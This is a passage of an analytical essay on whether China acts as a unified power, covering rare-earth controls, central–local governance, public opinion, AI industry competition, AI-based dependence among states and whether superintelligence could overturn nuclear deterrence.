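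India has balanced and hedged at different times. After Chinese troops killed 20 Indian soldiers in a border clash in June 2020, India banned dozens of Chinese apps and invited Australia back into its naval exercises with the United States and Japan. In October 2024 India and China agreed on border patrols. In August 2025 the Trump administration raised tariffs on Indian goods to 50%, and a few days later Prime Minister Narendra Modi went to China for the first time in seven years.

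Much of Southeast Asia hedges more consistently. Vietnam raised the United States to its highest diplomatic rank in September 2023 and welcomed Xi three months later. Chinese soldiers marched in two Vietnamese parades in 2025, while Vietnam kept enlarging the islands it holds in the disputed South China Sea. The ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asks officials, academics and business people in the region whether they would side with China or the United States if they had to choose. In 2024, 50.5% chose China, but in 2025, 52.3% chose the United States.

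These cases count against the claim by Kang, Wong and Chan that East Asian states show no particular fear of China. But they fall short of an Asian NATO, because most of the commitments are between the United States and a single partner. No treaty obliges Japan to fight for the Philippines or India to fight for Japan. Doshi and the former American official Kurt Campbell want the allies to combine their markets, factories and armed forces. They call this plan "allied scale", and Doshi explained it to ChinaTalk. The plan would require the United States to treat its allies as partners, which American tariffs have made harder.

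### The rare-earth controls

China's control of rare earths is its clearest means of coercing a great power without fighting. In April 2025, as American tariffs on Chinese goods rose to 125%, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them. Carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for several days in May. Scobell and He say American officials had instead expected the tariffs to make China give in.

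The two governments negotiated pauses in Geneva, London and Stockholm, but on 9 October China announced much wider controls. It added five more metals and required foreign companies to get Chinese licences even for some goods made outside China, if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1% of their value. Exports for advanced chips, and for AI research with possible military uses, would need case-by-case approval. The United States had long used similar rules to stop foreign companies from selling chips to China. The October rules were the closest China had come to setting rules for the whole world economy. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, China suspended them for a year but kept the April licences.

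The controls worked in the short run, since the truce eased American export restrictions as well as tariffs. They also encouraged other countries to find new suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine. The Pentagon also guaranteed the company $110 a kilogram for its main product for ten years, when the market price was about $60. Chinese producers could otherwise cut prices and bankrupt a new competitor. The United States and Australia signed an agreement in October to finance mines and refineries, and in February 2026 Trump announced a $12 billion stockpile of critical minerals.

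Japan's experience shows how long the search for other suppliers can take. Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped for about two months in 2010 after a collision near the Senkaku Islands. Japan then financed the Australian company Lynas, built up stocks and redesigned products to use less of the metals. Ten years later, it still bought about 60% of its rare earths from China, down from about 90%. Lynas did not produce separated dysprosium, a heavy rare earth that keeps magnets working at high temperatures, until May 2025. China can therefore use this leverage for years, but each time it does, governments elsewhere have more reason to pay for expensive alternatives.

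## Whether China acts as one homogeneous power

China's rare-earth industry evaded Beijing's export limits for years before the controls of 2025, when China seemed to act as one power because a single ministry decided which shipments could leave the country. In a 2012 white paper, the Chinese government admitted that foreign customs offices had recorded 59% more rare earths arriving from China in 2007 than Chinese customs had recorded leaving. Smugglers probably account for most of the difference.

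Debates about AI often treat China as one actor. The LessWrong post *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* and its comments compare the values that the American and Chinese governments would build into AI, as if each government had one set of values. But one commenter points out that the Communist Party's control of China is not total, though it is much greater than Western governments' control of their countries.

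"Homogeneous" can mean that one centre commands a country, that its people share the same beliefs, or that its parts behave in the same way. Some of these often occur without the others. Conscripts with opposite politics can march in step under one officer, while officials who share a cause and receive the same order may still carry it out in different ways. A power could dominate others through central command alone, but only if the people who carry out its orders understand them as the centre intended.

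### Huang's scale and scope

The economist Yasheng Huang argues that China has been unusually homogeneous since the sixth century and has suffered greatly for it. In China Leadership Monitor's *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023), an interview about his book of the same name, Huang defines "scale" as homogeneity and "scope" as diversity. Scale lets a country pursue one policy everywhere, and scope gives it new ideas. A country needs both, but they often conflict. In a longer interview, The China Project's *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023), Huang says that India has too much scope and today's China too much scale.

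The civil service exam is the main mechanism in this theory. Earlier dynasties had held occasional oral exams for recommended men. The Sui dynasty made the exam regular and opened it much more widely. The first Ming emperor later paid for about 2,300 preparatory schools, nearly one for each of the roughly 2,400 administrative units. Candidates had to master some 300,000 to 400,000 characters of Confucian text. Huang thinks this trained all of them, including those who failed the exam, to defer to the emperor and not to question doctrine. It also took up the best years of the country's most ambitious men and left few of them for science, commerce or any organisation that could rival the state. China had merchants, monks and scholars, but no independent church or universities.

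Huang finds that Chinese inventiveness declined gradually over the centuries after the exams began. The Song dynasty fits this account poorly because it greatly expanded the exams, yet its subjects developed movable type, gunpowder weapons and the mariner's compass. Any effect the exams had over several centuries is also hard to separate from the effects of other causes, such as unification, which the Sui brought about around when the exams began. Officials who studied the same books also still disagreed. Wang Anshi and Sima Guang both passed the highest exam, then led opposite sides of a bitter eleventh-century dispute over taxes and state lending.

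Huang sees GDP growth, the measure by which the Party judged local officials after 1978, as a modern equivalent of the exam. During the reform period China combined scale with scope, because companies and universities could borrow money and ideas from abroad. Huang dates the end of this period to 2018, when China abolished the presidential term limit, and thinks Xi has since kept the scale but destroyed much of the scope.

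### Command under Xi

Xi has strengthened central command. Party commissions now make many decisions that ministries used to make, and Party inspectors punished 889,000 people in 2024. In July 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects. The industry collapsed within months, and no province could protect its own firms. New Oriental, the best-known company, dismissed 60,000 people.

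A February 2026 essay in China Books Review argues that one-party rule in China never stopped being totalitarian. The Party gave up class struggle and embraced capitalism, but it kept the institutions of total control. The tutoring ban supports this view, since companies had operated freely for years only because the Party let them.

Xi's purges show that he can remove even his top generals but cannot take their loyalty for granted. Six generals joined him on the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, in October 2022. By January 2026 he had removed five of them or placed them under investigation. He faces an agency problem, a gap between what a ruler wants and what the people acting for the ruler do. Punishing more people may narrow the gap, but it also gives officials reasons to hide bad news and avoid decisions. Chinese newspapers complain of officials who "lie flat",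 doing as little as possible to avoid blame.

### Who does the governing

The best-known alternative to the view that China acts with a single will is "fragmented authoritarianism". As Brødsgaard recounts, Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg introduced the idea in 1988 to describe a strong party-state that also contains fragmenting forces. In their account, a ministry has the same rank as a province, so neither can give the other a binding order, and they have to bargain unless a top leader steps in. Ministries and provinces with different interests in electricity, shipping and flood control argued for decades over the Three Gorges Dam. When the national legislature voted on it in 1992, about a third of the delegates voted against it or abstained, which was extraordinary for a body that usually approves everything.

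Lieberthal acknowledged the model's limits in *The "Fragmented Authoritarianism" Model and Its Limitations*. Much of the early evidence came from economic projects, where officials have money to bargain over. The army and the propaganda system may work differently.

Chenggang Xu (2011), in *The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development*, calls China's system "regionally decentralised authoritarianism", in which the Party centre controls appointments while local governments run most of the economy. In the early 2000s, local governments accounted for about 70% of public spending in China, compared with 46% for state and local governments in the United States, 40% in Germany and 38% in Russia, even though those three countries are federations.

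| Year | Local share of government revenue (%) | Local share of government spending (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1953 | 17 | 26 |
| 1959 | 76 | 54 |
| 1978 | 85 | 53 |
| 1993 | 78 | 72 |
| 1994 | 44 | 70 |
| 2005 | 48 | 74 |
| 2024 | 54 | 86 |

The figures up to 2005 come from Xu, and those for 2024 from the Finance Ministry's budget report. The local share of revenue jumped in the Great Leap Forward, when Mao handed most state factories to local governments, and fell in 1994, when Beijing took a larger share of taxes. But the local share of spending has risen further under Xi, even as he concentrated political authority.

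Local governments can spend a lot without having much autonomy, because Beijing can tell a province what to spend money on. They also spend far more than they raise. If total revenue and spending were about equal in 2005, local governments depended on Beijing for roughly a third of their money (1 − 48 ÷ 74 = 35%). The constitution also lets the centre take back any power it has delegated. *The Post-Mao Reform and Its Cessation* (Xu 2025), a chapter of a later book, argues that the centre has done this and describes a return to rigid totalitarian control.

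Beijing controls local officials mainly through appointments. Each level of government chooses the leaders of the level below and signs contracts with them that set targets. Township contracts, for example, include soft targets and hard targets. The hard targets are mostly economic and affect bonuses. Above these are priority targets with "veto power", such as keeping public order. An official who misses one may lose any chance of promotion, whatever else he has achieved. In one county that Xu describes, the leaders of the three best townships won the title of "advanced leader" each year, and the bottom 5% of officials were publicly disgraced. Beijing also moves governors between provinces, and they stay in each for about four years on average.

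Huang compares these incentives to stock options. An employer who cannot watch every employee can instead reward results and let employees decide how to achieve them. Huang admits there is no direct evidence that the Party designed the system for this purpose. The system also has a weakness, since officials work for the measured result rather than the benefits the ruler hoped it would bring.

### How an order changes on its way down

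The energy target in China's 2006–2010 plan shows how this happens. The central government wanted to cut the energy used per unit of GDP by about 20%, mainly by making industry more efficient. It divided the target among the provinces, and Hebei, the steel-making province that surrounds Beijing, was assigned a 20% cut. Hebei then set targets for its cities, which set targets for their counties. In 2007 the central government made missing the energy target enough to block an official's promotion.

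National energy use per unit of GDP rose slightly in the first half of 2010, with only months left to meet the national target for reducing it, and Premier Wen Jiabao demanded action with an "iron hand". Replacing inefficient machinery takes years, so officials in Anping, a Hebei county that makes wire mesh, cut off the electricity in rotation, affecting homes, traffic lights and even a hospital. Hebei reported a 20.1% cut in energy use per unit of GDP. In other provinces, factories ran diesel generators during the power cuts, which wasted fuel and contributed to a diesel shortage that autumn. Central planners had to tell local governments not to cut power to households.

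The target reached Anping almost unchanged, but its purpose was lost between the province and the county because officials' careers depended only on the number. The order changed most where someone had to turn the number into action. The tutoring ban avoided this problem because Beijing wanted the companies closed, and inspectors could easily see whether a company was still teaching. Central command in China works best when the order is to stop something visible, and less well when officials have to build something or when the centre relies on their own reports of what they did.

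The worst case was the Great Leap Forward, when local officials competed to report record harvests. The state took grain based on those reports, which helped cause the famine. The reports would have made the country look united to anyone reading them in Beijing.

### Local experiments

Beijing also gives deliberately incomplete orders. *Experimentation under Hierarchy* (Heilmann 2008) describes how local governments try out policies while the centre keeps ultimate control. The classic example is farming reform, which began when villagers in Anhui secretly divided their collective land among households in 1978. Provincial leaders protected them, and the practice spread until Beijing made it national policy. Xu adds that central leaders could allow a risky trial without endorsing it, so none of them had to take the blame if it failed.

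In *How China Escaped the Poverty Trap* (2016), the political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang describes China's system as "directed improvisation". The central government forbids some things, clearly demands others and stays vague about the rest, which lets local officials adapt policy to local conditions. A poor inland county and a port city can pursue growth in very different ways while both follow the central government's instructions.

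Such experiments were common well after the early reforms. VoxChina's *Laboratories of Autocracy* traces policy initiatives from 2004 to 2020 and finds that about 80% began with local governments. Beijing later turned nearly a quarter of those into national pilots or directives. These made up almost a fifth of all the initiatives, about as many as Beijing started itself. Local governments often rewrote national policies to suit their own needs.

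But Beijing learns less from policy experiments than it seems to. According to *Policy Experimentation in China*, which covers trials since 1980, more than 80% took place in localities more developed than average. Local politicians also put in extra resources to make the trials succeed. Neither advantage was available when a policy went national, and the central government didn't fully allow for this. This is another agency problem, because an official who wants promotion will make a trial look good whether or not the policy works.

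Under Xi, the centre starts more of the experiments. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* argues, based on two cities' efforts to attract foreign investment, that experimenting was once a choice and is now an obligation. In industrial policy, Tsai and Lin find in *A Supplement to Heilmann’s “Experimentation Under Hierarchy”* that a central document now gives approval first, and localities then write their own policies and report back. According to The Tokyo Foundation, even Made in China 2025, the plan to lead in advanced manufacturing, relied on experiments that local governments largely started themselves. Xi has therefore reduced local governments' freedom to choose their goals more than their freedom to decide how to meet them.

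### What Chinese people believe

Surveys show real disagreement in China, even though the Party controls schools and the media. The largest body of evidence comes from a website that Peking University students and researchers set up in 2007. Visitors rated 50 political, economic and social statements on a four-point scale, and 460,532 people completed the test between 2012 and 2014. Most respondents were young men, so *China's Ideological Spectrum* (Pan and Xu) uses a sample of 10,000 drawn to match the urban population by age, sex and province.

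They found three linked dimensions of opinion. People who favoured democratic institutions were more likely to favour free markets, and less likely to be nationalists or hold traditional social values. These people were also richer and better educated on average, and more common in Guangdong, Shanghai and Beijing than in poorer provinces such as Guizhou and Henan.

People's views on one issue predicted their views on others less well than in the United States. Guessing the most common answer to each question was right 61% of the time. Knowing where a person stood on the most important dimension of opinion raised this to 69%, and knowing where they stood on three raised it to 73%. In comparable American surveys, one dimension predicts 79% of answers. Chinese opinion is therefore less divided into two camps, though people still disagree. This may help the Communist Party, because its critics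 want different things. Richer people who want more democracy often approve of its market reforms, while poorer people who dislike those reforms tend to support its rule and its nationalism.

These views seem fairly stable over time. In *Gauging preference stability under authoritarianism*, Pan and Xu (2025) surveyed 891 urban adults and reached 55% of them again a month later. They also surveyed 992 first-year students and reached about 80% again a year later. On most topics, the correlation between the adults' first and second answers was about 0.75, similar to the figure in American surveys. The people who answered twice may have had firmer opinions than those who dropped out, but the result counts against the idea that the Party can change beliefs at will through propaganda.

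Fear makes direct questions about the Party less reliable. *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (Truex, 2025) describes an online survey in which about 95% of people supported Xi when asked directly, but only 65–70% did in a list experiment. In a list experiment, people say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. One group's list has only harmless statements, and the other's adds the sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 2 statements on average and the second with 2.67, then about 67% agree with the sensitive one. Some other studies find a smaller gap or none.

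Truex also reports a study in which 42% of respondents opposed the present system. About half of those opponents also rejected multi-party democracy. Jee and Zhang call this group "non-democratic critics" in *Oppose Autocracy without Support for Democracy*. In another survey, 55% of respondents found unification with Taiwan by force acceptable and 55% found the status quo acceptable, which means many accepted both. These were online samples, which overrepresent young, urban and educated people. Truex has never seen a survey that adequately represented Tibetans or Uyghurs, who have some of the strongest reasons to disagree with the government.

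Culture is broader than politics. *Beyond WEIRD Psychology*, by Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues, measures cultural differences with the fixation index, a statistic from genetics. The index is the share of all variation in people's answers that lies between groups. Suppose 60% of people in one region and 40% in another of equal size agree with a statement. The variance between the regions is 0.1² = 0.01 and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the index is 0.04. The other 96% of the variation is among people in the same region. Using the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions, Muthukrishna and colleagues found that the United States is relatively homogeneous from region to region. A federal democracy with fierce party politics can evidently be quite uniform in culture, so a country's form of government is a poor guide to how alike its people are.

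Nations can still have recognisable cultural patterns. *Machine Learning Culture* describes software that learned to tell people from two countries apart by their survey answers. Across 59 countries, it distinguished people in China from others with an average accuracy of 98%. The cultures closest to China's included those of Hong Kong, Taiwan, Spain and Sweden. Because Taiwan is culturally close to China but governed separately, a shared culture is not enough to infer political unity.

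### The end of zero-COVID

From 2020 to 2022, China tried to stop every outbreak of COVID-19 through mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. The policy showed how much the central government could command. In spring 2022, Shanghai confined most of its 25 million people to their homes for about two months. In May, Xi and the other top leaders ordered officials to resist anyone who doubted or distorted the policy.

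On 11 November 2022 the central government shortened quarantine and told local officials to stop adding restrictions of their own, but it kept the goal of suppressing outbreaks. Officials knew that an outbreak could end their careers, whereas an excessive lockdown rarely had. Shijiazhuang, Hebei's capital, closed many of its free testing sites, which led to rumours that the city was a trial for reopening. Within about a week, it was testing whole districts again and telling people to stay at home. Elsewhere, lockdowns continued much as before.

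On 24 November 2022, a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had slowed the rescue. Protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. Guangzhou lifted many of its lockdowns on 30 November, and on 7 December the central government abandoned most of its zero-Covid policy. The protests probably hastened the change, but the virus was already spreading too fast to contain and local governments were running out of money. Guangdong alone spent 71 billion yuan, about $10 billion, on pandemic control that year.

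The reversal could be so fast only because one centre could decide for the whole country. The speed was also dangerous, because the virus then spread almost everywhere at once. Only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster by early November. The government reported about 60,000 hospital deaths in the five weeks after the reversal. Hong Xiao and colleagues, writing in JAMA Network Open in 2023, estimated 1.87 million excess deaths in two months (range 0.71 million to 4.43 million). They relied on university obituaries and internet searches for funeral services because the official data were poor. If provinces had been able to reopen at different times, the first ones could have warned the others.

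### Electric cars and AI

Much of China's electric car industry grew out of rivalry between cities, although it is often presented as a triumph of central planning. In 2009 the central government began a programme to put at least 1,000 electric vehicles a year on the roads of each of ten cities, and later expanded it to 25. Many cities favoured local manufacturers. Shenzhen filled its bus and taxi fleets with vehicles from BYD, which is based there. In 2020 the city of Hefei and other state investors put 7 billion yuan into Nio, a carmaker close to bankruptcy, in return for about 24% of its Chinese business and a headquarters in the city.

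The rivalry produced cheap, good cars and far too many companies. The consultancy AlixPartners counted 129 brands selling electric and hybrid cars in China in 2024 and expected only 15 to be financially viable by 2030. After BYD cut some prices by as much as 34% in May 2025, the central government stepped up a campaign against "involution", its term for exhausting competition that benefits no one. In July Xi complained that every province seemed to choose the same projects, naming AI, computing power and electric vehicles. His complaint suggests that local governments don't simply carry out his wishes.

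In China's AI industry, too, companies and cities compete with each other. DeepSeek, created by a Hangzhou hedge fund, competes with Alibaba in the same city, with Moonshot, Zhipu, Baidu and ByteDance in Beijing, and with others in Shanghai and Shenzhen. When DeepSeek released a very cheap model in May 2024, Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97% and Baidu made two free. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had argued that closed models were better, but after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Baidu released the weights of its models for anyone to use. In Nanjing, official media asked why their city had not produced a DeepSeek.

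Local governments also rushed to build data centres for AI. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that companies and local governments had announced more than 500 such projects in two years, and cited Chinese media estimates that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was unused. This was a great waste for a country short of advanced chips. A planner with full control would have put those chips where the best researchers could use them.

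Beijing still sets limits for all these companies. Public chatbots must follow its censorship rules, and in 2025 regulators told large technology companies to stop buying some of Nvidia's chips, although many engineers preferred them. Chinese AI companies therefore face similar restrictions on what they can say, but their strategies differ widely.

### Concentration or competition?

China's economy grew an average of 4.4% a year before 1978 and 9.5% a year from 1978 to 2005. Xu reports that productivity gains (more output from the same labour and capital) accounted for 11% of growth in the earlier period and 40% in the later one. Growth was faster when local governments had more freedom to experiment and private companies could compete, which suggests that competition mattered more than concentration.

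China's economy was also less centralized than the Soviet Union's. Soviet planning gave each ministry its own industry, so the failure of one large factory could hold up the whole country. When reform began, China had hundreds of fairly self-contained regional economies, and 300 of its counties had steel plants. This duplication was inefficient, but it let one region try markets without disrupting the rest, and others could copy it if it succeeded.

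Competition alone cannot explain the growth, because provinces also competed in the Great Leap Forward, with disastrous results. Competition after 1978 rewarded different things, and factory exports are harder to fake than harvests. Even so, Liaoning province admitted in 2017 that it had faked economic data for years. Scholars disagree about how much growth helped officials' careers. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou (2005) found that provincial leaders with faster growth were more likely to win promotion. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu (2012) found no such effect among members of the Party's Central Committee, for whom connections to top leaders mattered more.

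Olivier Blanchard and Andrei Shleifer (2001) give the best argument that central power was necessary too. Russia also decentralised in the 1990s, but its local governments often preyed on new companies or protected old ones from them. Blanchard and Shleifer think that China's local governments did much less of this because Beijing was strong enough to reward or punish their leaders. On this view, China grew quickly because many local governments competed under one authority that could change the rules and remove local leaders. Cheap labour and access to foreign markets, among other causes, also contributed, and we can't measure the Party's share because we can't observe the same reforms without it.

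If this explanation is right, Xi's campaign against involution is also risky. Closing weak carmakers and idle data centres would save money, but officials could also close a company that might have become important. No official in Beijing predicted that DeepSeek would force its larger rivals to change course.

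## How a state could dominate others through AI

A divided state can still dominate others if it controls something they need or has weapons they can't resist. Writers on AI describe both routes. Other countries might come to rely on a few suppliers of chips, computing power and AI models, so that the state controlling those suppliers could set conditions for access. Or one state might reach superintelligence first and gain a decisive strategic advantage. Nuclear weapons might protect a country from conquest by a state with superintelligence, but they do little against dependence, because nobody would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over lost access to an AI model.

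### AI empires

The historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford doctoral candidate Lisa Klaassen and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt described how a state could dominate others through their dependence on it in a Foreign Affairs essay of 20 October 2026. They argue that the United States and China have each built a new kind of empire in a few years. Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026) reports that they compare these empires with nineteenth-century Britain and trace its power less to its colonies than to its control over access to coaling stations, the Suez Canal and undersea telegraph cables, which other countries needed to trade and communicate.

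The argument starts with the scarcity of the resources AI needs. From the 1970s to the 2010s, companies could copy software for almost nothing and run it on cheap chips. But AI models improve with more parameters, training data and computing power, which take energy, minerals, advanced chips and a lot of money. Countries without a minimum of these cannot compete, which leaves the most advanced models to a handful of American and Chinese companies.

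Governments and businesses outside the United States and China become customers of American and Chinese AI suppliers. The Chinese translation *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (虎嗅网, 2026) gives the examples of a government that runs public services on a model it cannot inspect, and a business whose product relies on an interface that the supplier could reprice or shut down overnight. Poorer countries also supply the inputs. Congo and Indonesia export minerals, and workers in Kenya and the Philippines label training data for a few dollars an hour. The American and Chinese governments can then cut off or restore the supply of chips, minerals or models as they choose.

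In June 2026, as Douthat recounts in *Algorithmic war*, the Trump administration used its export-control powers to forbid anyone abroad, and any foreign national in the United States, to use Anthropic's model Fable. Anthropic took this as a requirement to shut the model down for everyone, and restored it on 1 July. So Washington can cut off the whole world from a model with one order, but this order cut off Americans too. It also came out of a dispute over the model's safeguards, and Washington demanded nothing from foreign governments. To dominate other states in this way, Washington would have to make access conditional on their policies, and do so for every American supplier at once, or customers would switch to another American supplier.

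Pax Silica, the State Department's group for countries in the AI supply chain, comes closer to conditional access. Internazionale's *L'impero statunitense colpisce ancora* (2026) describes its aim as tying members to American computing infrastructure and keeping them away from China's. Its first site is an "economic security zone" in the Philippines, where the United States reportedly asked for American jurisdiction and immunity for its staff. The Philippine government objected, but the project is going ahead. Elsewhere, a billion-dollar data centre in Kenya has stalled, and Mexico's president has said that the country must not become the world's data centre.

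The Ming also sought influence by giving market access to kings who sent tribute missions, but most of those kings kept their own foreign policies. Market access won deference much more often than control. Governments may find AI harder to give up than silk or porcelain, especially if they have replaced their own staff with a foreign model, but no state has yet used AI to dictate another's foreign policy.

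The United States and China also depend on each other and on other countries. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* points out that the United States has been easing its own threats to persuade adversaries not to cripple vital parts of the US economy, as China nearly did with rare earths. Two of the tightest bottlenecks in AI are outside both countries. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. American pressure has kept ASML's best machines out of China, but the Dutch government had to agree.

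Most countries have no company like ASML. Tugendhat and Ahlberg's *The Two Empires of AI* considers a country sovereign in AI only if it can design, train, run and secure its own advanced models. Building useful applications on someone else's model is not enough. By this high standard, nearly every country is dependent today. But nearly every country also depends on others for aircraft engines and operating systems, and countries that import these still defy their suppliers. Dependence gives a supplier power when the buyer has no substitute and would suffer quickly without the product.

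### Can anyone afford an AI empire?

Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt think the AI race may depend less on who first builds artificial general intelligence than on who can keep paying. According to the introduction in 虎嗅网, they argue that a great power can have any two of a technological lead, global strategic commitments and generous welfare at home, but can hardly have all three.

Britain is again the main example. In 1906 it launched the *Dreadnought*, a battleship so advanced that it made older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany could then compete from a nearly equal start. Britain almost doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914, while a new government was introducing old-age pensions. By 1945 two world wars had left it with debts of about 249% of GDP. It built a welfare state and gave up most of its empire.

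The United States may be under similar strain. In 2024 it spent about $881 billion on interest and $874 billion on defence, and on its present course it will spend twice as much on interest as on defence by about 2036. China's local governments owe trillions of dollars that do not appear in their official accounts.

In a note on Substack, Andrew Watt objects that the essay confuses financial claims with real resources. A government that owes money in its own currency cannot be forced into default, so Watt sees these debts as a problem for policy and regulation, not a crushing burden. This answers the comparison with Britain in 1945 fairly well, because Britain owed a lot of its debt abroad and needed dollars. But real resources can still run short, since an electrician wiring a data centre cannot also work in a shipyard.

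Today's spending on AI also looks affordable. Large American technology companies have committed more than $600 billion, about 2% of American GDP, to capital spending for 2026, and private investors are paying for it. The Soviet Union spent several times that share of its GDP on defence for decades. China reportedly plans to spend $295 billion over five years on a national network of data centres, or about 0.3% of its GDP a year. The squeeze that Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt describe would come only if spending grew several times larger, or if AI companies failed and the government had to rescue them.

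The United States had all three in the 1960s, when it led the world in technology, fought in Vietnam and created Medicare. This contributed to inflation and to the end of the dollar's link to gold in 1971, but the country remained a superpower. The trilemma puts real pressure on great powers, but they can withstand it for a long time.

### Who leads in AI

American companies had the strongest public models in early December 2026, and Chinese companies had the best open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download and run. China is also ahead in electricity and robots.

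| Measure | United States | China | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notable AI models released | 59 | 35 | 2025 |
| Private investment in AI | about $286 billion | about $12 billion | 2025 |
| Newly funded AI companies | 1,953 | 161 | 2025 |
| Generating capacity added | about 200 GW | nearly 2,000 GW | since 2020 |
| Industrial robots installed | about 34,000 | about 295,000 | 2024 |

The figures for models, investment and companies come from Stanford's AI Index 2026. Zee News' *AI की अगली महाशक्ति कौन* reports them in Hindi, with amounts in rupees. The electricity figures come from The Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and the robot figures come from the International Federation of Robotics.

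Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt put the American lead over China in chatbots and software tools at about six months, and The Freedom Frequency puts it at six to nine months. Stanford's index found a gap in measured performance of only 2.7% in March 2026 and concluded that the gap had effectively closed. These estimates are compatible, because a model can be six months behind its rival and still score almost as well. But the March figure predates Mythos, which Anthropic first showed only to the American government and selected firms. Public rankings cannot include models that laboratories keep private, so they probably understate the American lead.

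**Chips.** The United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China, according to The Freedom Frequency. American export controls are a large part of the reason, although President Trump relaxed them in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China a better chip. Chinese companies make up for some of the shortage with more efficient software and with distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation can keep a country close behind the leader, but only while there is a stronger model to copy.

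The ten-to-one ratio overstates China's advantage in electricity, because much of its new capacity is solar and wind power, which cannot run all the time. The advantage is still large enough that power hardly limits Chinese AI. Goldman Sachs expected China's data centres to have about 30 GW of capacity in 2025, equal to 1.5% of the generating capacity the country has added since 2020. In the United States, the grid cannot keep up with demand from data centres, and residents of states such as Texas and Utah are resisting new ones.

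Researchers at MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face found that Chinese open-weight models accounted for 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than the American share of 15.8%. Hindustan Times' *AI wars*, an opinion column, reports that large American companies are turning to Chinese models to save money and keep their data away from the big American laboratories. These models spread Chinese influence but give Beijing little control, because nobody can switch off a copy that a customer has already downloaded. This influence is closer to Gramsci's kind of hegemony than to Britain's hold on the Suez Canal. Beijing could still stop Chinese companies from publishing new versions, and its censorship rules affect what the models will discuss.

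China installed more than eight times as many industrial robots as the United States in 2024. Infobae reports that Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt also consider China the leader in "embodied" AI, which controls machines. If AI's main effect is to automate factories, China may gain more from AI than the United States does, even with much worse models.

Neither the United States nor China could make the other dependent on it without becoming vulnerable itself. They could divide the rest of the world between them, with some governments running American models on American cloud services and others running Chinese models on their own machines.

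A lead in AI also has to become power of some other kind. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, argues that artificial general intelligence would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance to the state that built it. The AI would have to do particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. A system might design a better battery in a week, for example, and its owner would still need years to build the factories. CNAS lists five ways in which such AI could change the balance of power:

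- faster economic growth and more productive capacity
- influence over the information that people see
- new military capabilities
- a large-scale loss of control over the AI
- political effects that follow from all this, such as unrest over lost jobs

A state that builds AGI could end up weaker than before if it loses control of the AI or provokes unrest, so building AGI doesn't guarantee dominance. This argument is less persuasive for superintelligence, which might find ways around the bottlenecks that slow human engineers.

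### Aschenbrenner's case for getting there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome these obstacles within a few years. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, millions of copies would make years of AI progress in months and produce superintelligence. Superintelligence would then speed up research in every other field, including weapons, and a military without it would soon be hopelessly outclassed.

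Aschenbrenner's historical example is the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition was perhaps twenty or thirty years ahead of Iraq in technology, and it destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a ground war of about a hundred hours, with few losses. Superintelligence might quickly create a lead this large, so a head start of even a few months could be decisive.

Unlike Iraq, however, the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence might defeat those too. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and missile defences could shoot down any missiles that were left. Aschenbrenner also wants the United States and its allies to guard their models closely, because a stolen model would wipe out their lead.

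The Gulf War analogy has another weakness. Defeating Iraq's army did not give the United States control of Iraq, and when it invaded again in 2003 it found the country very hard to govern. Occupying China would raise the same problem on a far larger scale.

### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that superintelligence would cancel out nuclear weapons. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon argues in a 2025 RAND volume on the AI race that countermeasures could thwart attacks on nuclear arsenals, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. A threatened country could build more launchers and decoys, move them more often, or prepare to fire at the first warning of an attack, none of which requires advanced AI.

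Simple arithmetic supports Fearon. Suppose a defender has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one before it fires. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the attacker's chance per launcher rises to 99.9%, the chance of a survivor falls to about 10%. But if the defender builds another 500 launchers, the chance of a survivor rises again to about 45%. One surviving missile could destroy a city. The attacker could not rehearse the strike, so its leaders would have to trust an untested estimate, probably from the AI itself.

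The calculation assumes that each launcher survives or fails independently. A cyberattack on the command system could disable all of them at once, and then extra launchers would not help. Deterrence may therefore depend more on older precautions, such as giving submarine crews a way to act when they lose contact with their government, than on the number of missiles. Fearon's argument is stronger against the threat of drones hunting down submarines than against the threat of an attack on communications.

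Defenders would also have time to respond. Sceptics such as Fearon point out that even a brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production before it changes a war. Others expect spies to steal any breakthrough quickly. A superintelligence could design a perfect missile shield long before its owner had built one, and rivals would see the construction.

That delay would also be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* notes that the only nuclear attacks took place while one country had the bomb, which is some reason to fear a monopoly.

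### Three ways to lose the race

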